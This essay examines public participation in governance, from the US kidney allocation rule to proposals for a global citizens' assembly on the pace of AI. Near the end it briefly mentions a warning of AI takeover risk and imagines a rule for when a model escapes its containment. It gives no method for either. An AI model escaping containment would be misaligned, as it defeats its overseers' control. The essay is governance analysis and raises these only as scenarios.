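Members of an assembly can test a chatbot and find that it breaks the principle they wrote, but the developer may still do nothing. An older case, the US rule for deciding who gets a donated kidney, helps show what makes a decision-maker act.

### Rewriting the rule for donated kidneys

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for matching donated organs with patients. Its kidney waiting list had 92,696 people in July 2012. Its old rules mostly favoured whoever had waited longest, so a kidney that might work for decades could go to someone with only a few years to live, while a young patient could get an old kidney and later need another.

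In 2003 the network's board ordered a review, which led to a proposed objective called life years from transplant, or LYFT. *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* defines it as the difference between how long a patient can expect to live with a transplant and without one. Someone who would live 20 years with a new kidney and 8 without has a LYFT of 12. Someone who would live 10 years with one and 6 without has a LYFT of 4, and would rank lower even after waiting much longer.

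The committee in charge held a public forum on LYFT in Dallas in 2007, asked for written comments in 2008 and held another forum in St. Louis in 2009. Many people at the second forum opposed the idea, which would have moved kidneys from older to younger patients. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) describes a patient with polycystic kidney disease who objected that healthy habits had kept their kidneys working for longer, and that a rule favouring the young would turn this into a disadvantage.

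OPTN's 2012 *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* gives a more practical reason for dropping LYFT: a patient's priority could change greatly from one kidney to the next, and hospitals feared they couldn't keep everyone's medical tests up to date.

People at the St. Louis forum suggested something simpler, and the committee turned to age matching, which gives priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. KFF Health News reports that many experts thought this fairer than ignoring age. But the Justice Department objected. The committee's chair, John Friedewald, said officials had warned that age matching "could constitute age discrimination and be illegal, so we dropped it".

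The board adopted a third plan in June 2013. The best fifth of kidneys are offered first to children and some patients who are very hard to match, then to the fifth of adults expected to live longest after a transplant. Waiting time still largely decides who gets the rest, but it now runs from the start of dialysis, even if the patient joined the list years later. Stanford HAI describes the final rule differently, but the network's own documents are clear. The network gave hospitals time to update their patients' records first (OPTN, 2013), and the rule took effect in December 2014, 11 years after the review began. Tessler and colleagues' figure of 20 years may include later changes.

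The committee had simulated each plan. Its presentation to the board, OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2013), gives these results:

| Plan | Life years gained annually | Share of transplants going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
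| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

By these estimates, choosing the last plan over LYFT gave up about 17,400 years of life annually and raised older patients' share of transplants by 23 percentage points. Doctors could estimate both numbers, but they couldn't use medicine to determine whether the exchange was worth it.

Age still matters a great deal under the adopted rule. It counts towards the survival score, along with diabetes, time on dialysis and earlier transplants. The score put 97 per cent of patients aged 18 to 25 in the top fifth, compared with 10 per cent of those aged 46 to 55 and none of those over 55, who made up 46 per cent of the list. The Justice Department's objection removed a fixed age limit, but older patients still had almost no chance of priority for the best kidneys.

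### What happened to patients

The results were mixed. *Waiting-List and early posttransplant prognosis among ethnoracial groups* reports that yearly deaths on the waiting list fell among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients after December 2014. The growth in deaths had already slowed after 2010, so the new rule may not be the only cause. Black patients began to receive a share of transplants close to their share of the list. The committee had expected hospitals to discard fewer kidneys, but the discard rate hardly changed in the first five years. *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* suggests that middle-aged recipients may have suffered a disproportionate share of excess deaths after the change.

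A decade of consultation also missed some large problems. Stanford HAI notes that while people argued about age, few paid attention to the boundaries of the local areas that got first claim on a kidney, though waits could be 20 times as long in one area as in another. Geography became a major issue only after a New York woman who needed a lung sued in 2017. The network later removed the boundaries from kidney allocation. Two years on, OPTN's *Eliminate Use of DSA and Region from Kidney Allocation* found that transplant rates had risen by 29 per cent overall and 38 per cent for Black patients, although a before-and-after comparison can't show that the change caused all of the increase.

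Another problem was a kidney function formula that adjusted for race. It made many Black patients look healthier than they were, so their waiting time started too late. In 2013 one region had suggested letting patients backdate their waiting time, but the committee refused because it lacked reliable records. Ten years later the network began correcting waiting times. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* reports that 21,119 people had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time by June 2025, and that transplants among Black patients increased. The network could not have made that correction if the 2014 rule had been final.

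### Why the objections counted

David Robinson, who tells this story in *Voices in the Code*, concludes that public input was critical but that legal and political authorities limited it. The host of a Tech Policy Press discussion of the book, also titled *Voices in the Code*, calls the process inclusive and accountable. Both descriptions seem fair, and the network's documents show where the influence came from.

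The committee was writing a rule that every organ procurement organisation in the country had to follow, so changes to the draft affected who got a kidney. It published the proposal while changes were still possible, told commenters what each alternative would do, and recorded what happened to their comments. Some had asked it to drop a fixed blood-test limit for certain transplants, and it did. Eight opposed counting time on dialysis before a patient joined the list, but the committee kept that part because a cap would have disproportionately harmed minority patients. Sixteen commented on the survival score, including some who worried about its use of age, and the committee left the score unchanged.

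Patients had no vote, though, and surgeons and hospitals also objected to LYFT, so we can't tell how much the patients' objections mattered by themselves. The Age Discrimination Act had the clearest effect, because it ruled out age matching, which was being considered because of a public forum. The Act still has this effect. *Reconsidering Age Boundaries in Kidney Transplant Allocation* concludes that a plan to give young adults more priority would probably fail on legal and ethical grounds. A binding law can therefore block the public's suggestions as well as protect people from a committee's decisions.

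### Participation for show

Amsterdam's Participation Council could only advise, and the city took its advice on details but ignored its main point for 20 months. Critics call the worst version of this participation-washing, which means consulting people to make a decision look legitimate without giving them influence over it. Maas and Moreno Inglés quote Sloane and colleagues (2022), who denounced "exploitative and extractive forms of community involvement" in machine learning. They also cite Birhane and colleagues (2022), who warned that companies can use the results of participation for their own profit. Birhane and colleagues compared this with colonial rulers who took over local rules and authorities to strengthen their control.

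A company that gets free design advice from poor communities exploits them even if it follows the advice, and it could fix this by paying them. Ignoring the advice is a separate problem, even if the company pays generously, and it becomes participation-washing when the company cites the meetings as evidence that the public agreed.

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting public views on how AI should behave. OpenAI chose the subject and the teams, and said at the launch that the experiments weren't meant to bind its decisions, at least for now. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised the programme, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

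OpenAI set the agenda and nothing was binding, but it had said so beforehand, so the charge of deception is weak. The companies can also reasonably argue that an untested method might be badly designed or easy to manipulate, and that a company that obeyed it would still be responsible for any harm. OpenAI can add that it changed parts of its Model Spec after the 2025 consultation and published its reasons for refusing a popular request.

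That defence gets weaker with time. Meta held online deliberations with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022, and Anthropic trained a model on principles from the public in 2023. Anthropic later used an AI to interview nearly 81,000 Claude users in a single week. Landemore concludes that the companies have their proof of concept but lack the will to use it. Answering an AI's questions isn't deliberation, so the interviews show only that a company can reach a lot of people. Even so, they make it harder to argue that asking the public is impractical.

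DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* asks whether an organisation can commission genuine oversight of itself. It probably can, if it gives up the power to cancel the process or suppress the result. A good test is whether the organisation would have acted differently if participants had said the opposite. The best evidence of this is a costly change it had previously resisted.

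### Ways to give a decision force

Maas and Moreno Inglés want participation to have "teeth", and look for them in law, external audits and different forms of ownership. The main options work differently:

| Means | What it adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to respond | The company must accept or reject each recommendation publicly, with reasons | It can politely reject them all |
| Veto | A new rule needs the panel's consent | The old rule stays, however bad it is |
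| Statute | Courts can enforce the rule | Legislators are slow and may write something else |
| Regulator | Officials can inspect, order changes and impose fines | The officials may want what the company wants |
| Audit | Outsiders check whether the system follows the rule | Nobody has to act on their findings |
| Public ownership | The public gets votes inside the company | The votes may be too few to matter |

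A duty to respond is the least demanding option, but it is still useful. Suppose a panel chooses a 5 per cent cut-off for the chatbot and the company has 60 days to answer. If the company picks 10 per cent instead, it has to explain why it thinks a poisoning is only nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, when the panel thought it was 19 times as bad. Journalists and legislators can then challenge that specific judgement, and an audit can later check whether the company uses the cut-off it announced.

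Without an outside authority over the company, however, all of this depends on goodwill. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a safety body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up. They modelled it on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. But FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, while the new body answers only to the companies that pay for it. In late September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies also signed a voluntary, "morally binding" White House accord on self-regulation.

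Ownership goes further than regulation because owners can change a company's aims. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes that the public hold "governing ownership stakes" in powerful AI companies. The word "governing" matters because a large stake can carry few votes. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and its founders own 20 million that carry ten votes each. A public fund that buys 30 million ordinary shares owns 30 per cent of the company but has only 30 million of its 280 million votes, or about 11 per cent. The fund might have more influence with a single special share that carries a veto over a few named decisions. Owners also want profits, and a public that depended on dividends from AI might become less cautious about it.

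New institutions also need one of these means. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a People's AI Constitution Council because the documents that companies write for their models now guide very powerful tools. If companies could ignore the council, it would be just another advisory panel.

Smaller institutions may find it easier to bind themselves, since a university can adopt AI rules without waiting for a legislature. *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?*, published in September 2026 by People Powered, an organisation that promotes participatory democracy, describes six universities that involved students in writing such rules. People Powered puts the students "in charge" in its headline, but in its summary it says they helped make the rules, which is a much smaller role. Checking which is right would mean comparing the students' draft with the rules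 each university enforces, and finding out who had the power to change the draft.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

No single university or government can bind the companies racing to build the most capable AI. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that this agreement isn't enough and propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both AI companies and governments. Patel and Wilson (2025) made a similar case in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*

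Landemore and Tang see a race among American companies within a larger race between the United States and China, with fear of rivals driving both. The companies use the larger race to excuse their own, because they can say that China will win if they slow down.

Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people see them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, the hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter leaves to chase a hare only for fear that somebody else will leave first. The stag stands for AI development slow enough to be safe, and the hare for a temporary lead.

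Some made-up payoffs for one company show what the argument depends on:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 6 | 4 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability q, slowing down is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 6q + 4(1 − q). Slowing down is better when q is above 0.5, so a company that trusts its rival enough will slow down without anybody forcing it. Landemore and Tang therefore want assurance rather than a world government, with verification that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace and a witness whom all sides believe. They doubt that evaluators can be that witness if the companies hire them and set the thresholds.

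The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will slow down. If each of nine rivals has a 90 per cent chance of slowing down, the chance that all nine do so is only 39 per cent, and the company should race. Each rival's chance would need to be about 93 per cent before the company should slow down too.

The argument also fails if somebody values the lead more than the stag. If the 6 in the table were 12, racing would be better for every value of q. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and a company with perfect verification would only learn that its rival had left itself vulnerable. President Trump's public statements suggest that he values the lead this much. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026)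 reports that he said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. Politicians sometimes bluff, and a serious accident could change how they see the payoffs. But if a government wants to win, an assembly can't get it to hold back by reassuring it that its rivals will do the same.

### Enforcement, speed and mandate

Someone would have to enforce the assembly's decision. Landemore's separate plan for a global AI constitution compares the constitution's force with that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. States that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips. This might work for broad principles, but it suits a decision about the pace of AI development less well, because a company could build a dangerous model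 long before its reputation suffered.

Verification has made some progress. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the evaluator METR employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. An assembly could use such reports to judge whether a company had kept its word, although Chinese developers would have to give evaluators access too. Even then, a company's own government might punish it for obeying the assembly. Austin reports that Trump has threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against any AI company that holds back its work.

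Landemore's plan has three stages. Within months, AI models would consult people around the world, mostly through the companies' own products, and draft an interim text. People would then discuss it with one another online. Finally, over several years, local and national assemblies would lead to a global one. The quick first stage is also the weakest, because it would depend on the companies' models to summarise what people want. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that found 25 leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries. Even months may be too long. Kornbluh quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, warning of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months.

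Like a panel on the chatbot's cut-off, an assembly could set its conditions in advance instead of keeping up with every model. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes that assemblies also review afterwards whether institutions respected those conditions, and that experts handle technical diagnosis. For example, an assembly might decide that if a model escapes its containment, no company may continue the training run until independent evaluators have confirmed the repair. The rule would be ready for an emergency only if someone had convened the assembly in time.

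Mandate is the hardest problem. Hendrix cites five polls from 2026 in which 55 to 77 per cent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Austin cites another in which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. These are good reasons for American politicians to act, but they don't authorise a body that most respondents have never heard of, and Americans are about 4 per cent of humanity. Austin objects that nobody elected the head of OpenAI to make such choices either. American voters did elect the president who rejects a slowdown, but people in countries such as Kenya and Brazil had no vote.

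Landemore concedes that an unrepresentative consultation would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of starting again. Until they did, women had to live under laws they'd had no part in making, so the example is a poor argument for accepting an unrepresentative consultation. A global assembly would be in a stronger position if parliaments or the United Nations promised beforehand to debate its conclusions and answer them by a fixed date, although this is much less power than its supporters want.

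### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

One campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, is already trying to get that kind of promise. It wants to build community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international AI governance, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. According to the summary in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the campaign's report argues that without public involvement AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash.

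The campaign launched the report in July 2026, the same month it held events in Geneva, where the UN was holding its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On 31 July it published recommendations for the next Dialogue, including practical steps for supporting a citizens' track, which suggests that the UN had not yet made the track a settled part of the Dialogue. By September the campaign was holding workshops to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies. This work is useful and doesn't need the UN's permission. But the Dialogue has no power to bind AI companies, so even a guaranteed seat there would let citizens influence the discussion without being able to require companies to change their models.

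### Questions for judging a process

An outsider who wants to know whether the public had any real influence can ask for evidence on each of these points:

| Question | Evidence to look for | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question? | The commissioning contract, the agenda and a list of subjects that members raised | Members kept raising something that the final report leaves out |
| Could people say no? | Dates of the first meeting, the purchase and the launch | The organisation had already bought the system |
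| Who took part? | The selection method, payments and numbers from each affected group | The organisation picked the members itself |
| What did the decision-maker promise? | A dated commitment from before the result, including any right to veto or amend | The promise appeared after the recommendations |
| What became of each recommendation? | A written response, and the rule before and after | The organisation adopted only what it had already planned |
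| Does the system follow the rule? | Independent tests, with separate results for difficult cases and affected groups | The company reports one average from its own tests |
| What happened to people? | Regular figures on errors, delays or harm for each group | Publication stops after the launch |
| Who can force a correction? | A law, contract or regulator's power, and a case in which someone used it | Only the organisation can reopen the decision |

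The answer to the fourth question also helps to show whether a process reaches level 2 of Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels.

The evidence is easier to get from some organisations than others. Many governments have to release documents on request, and journalists got the code of Amsterdam's model by asking for it. Private companies usually have no such duty, but anyone can save each version of a published constitution or model specification and compare them after a consultation. Contracts, discarded recommendations and test results are harder to get. If a company cites a consultation as proof of public support, it is fair to ask for all three, and to give the claim little weight if the company refuses.
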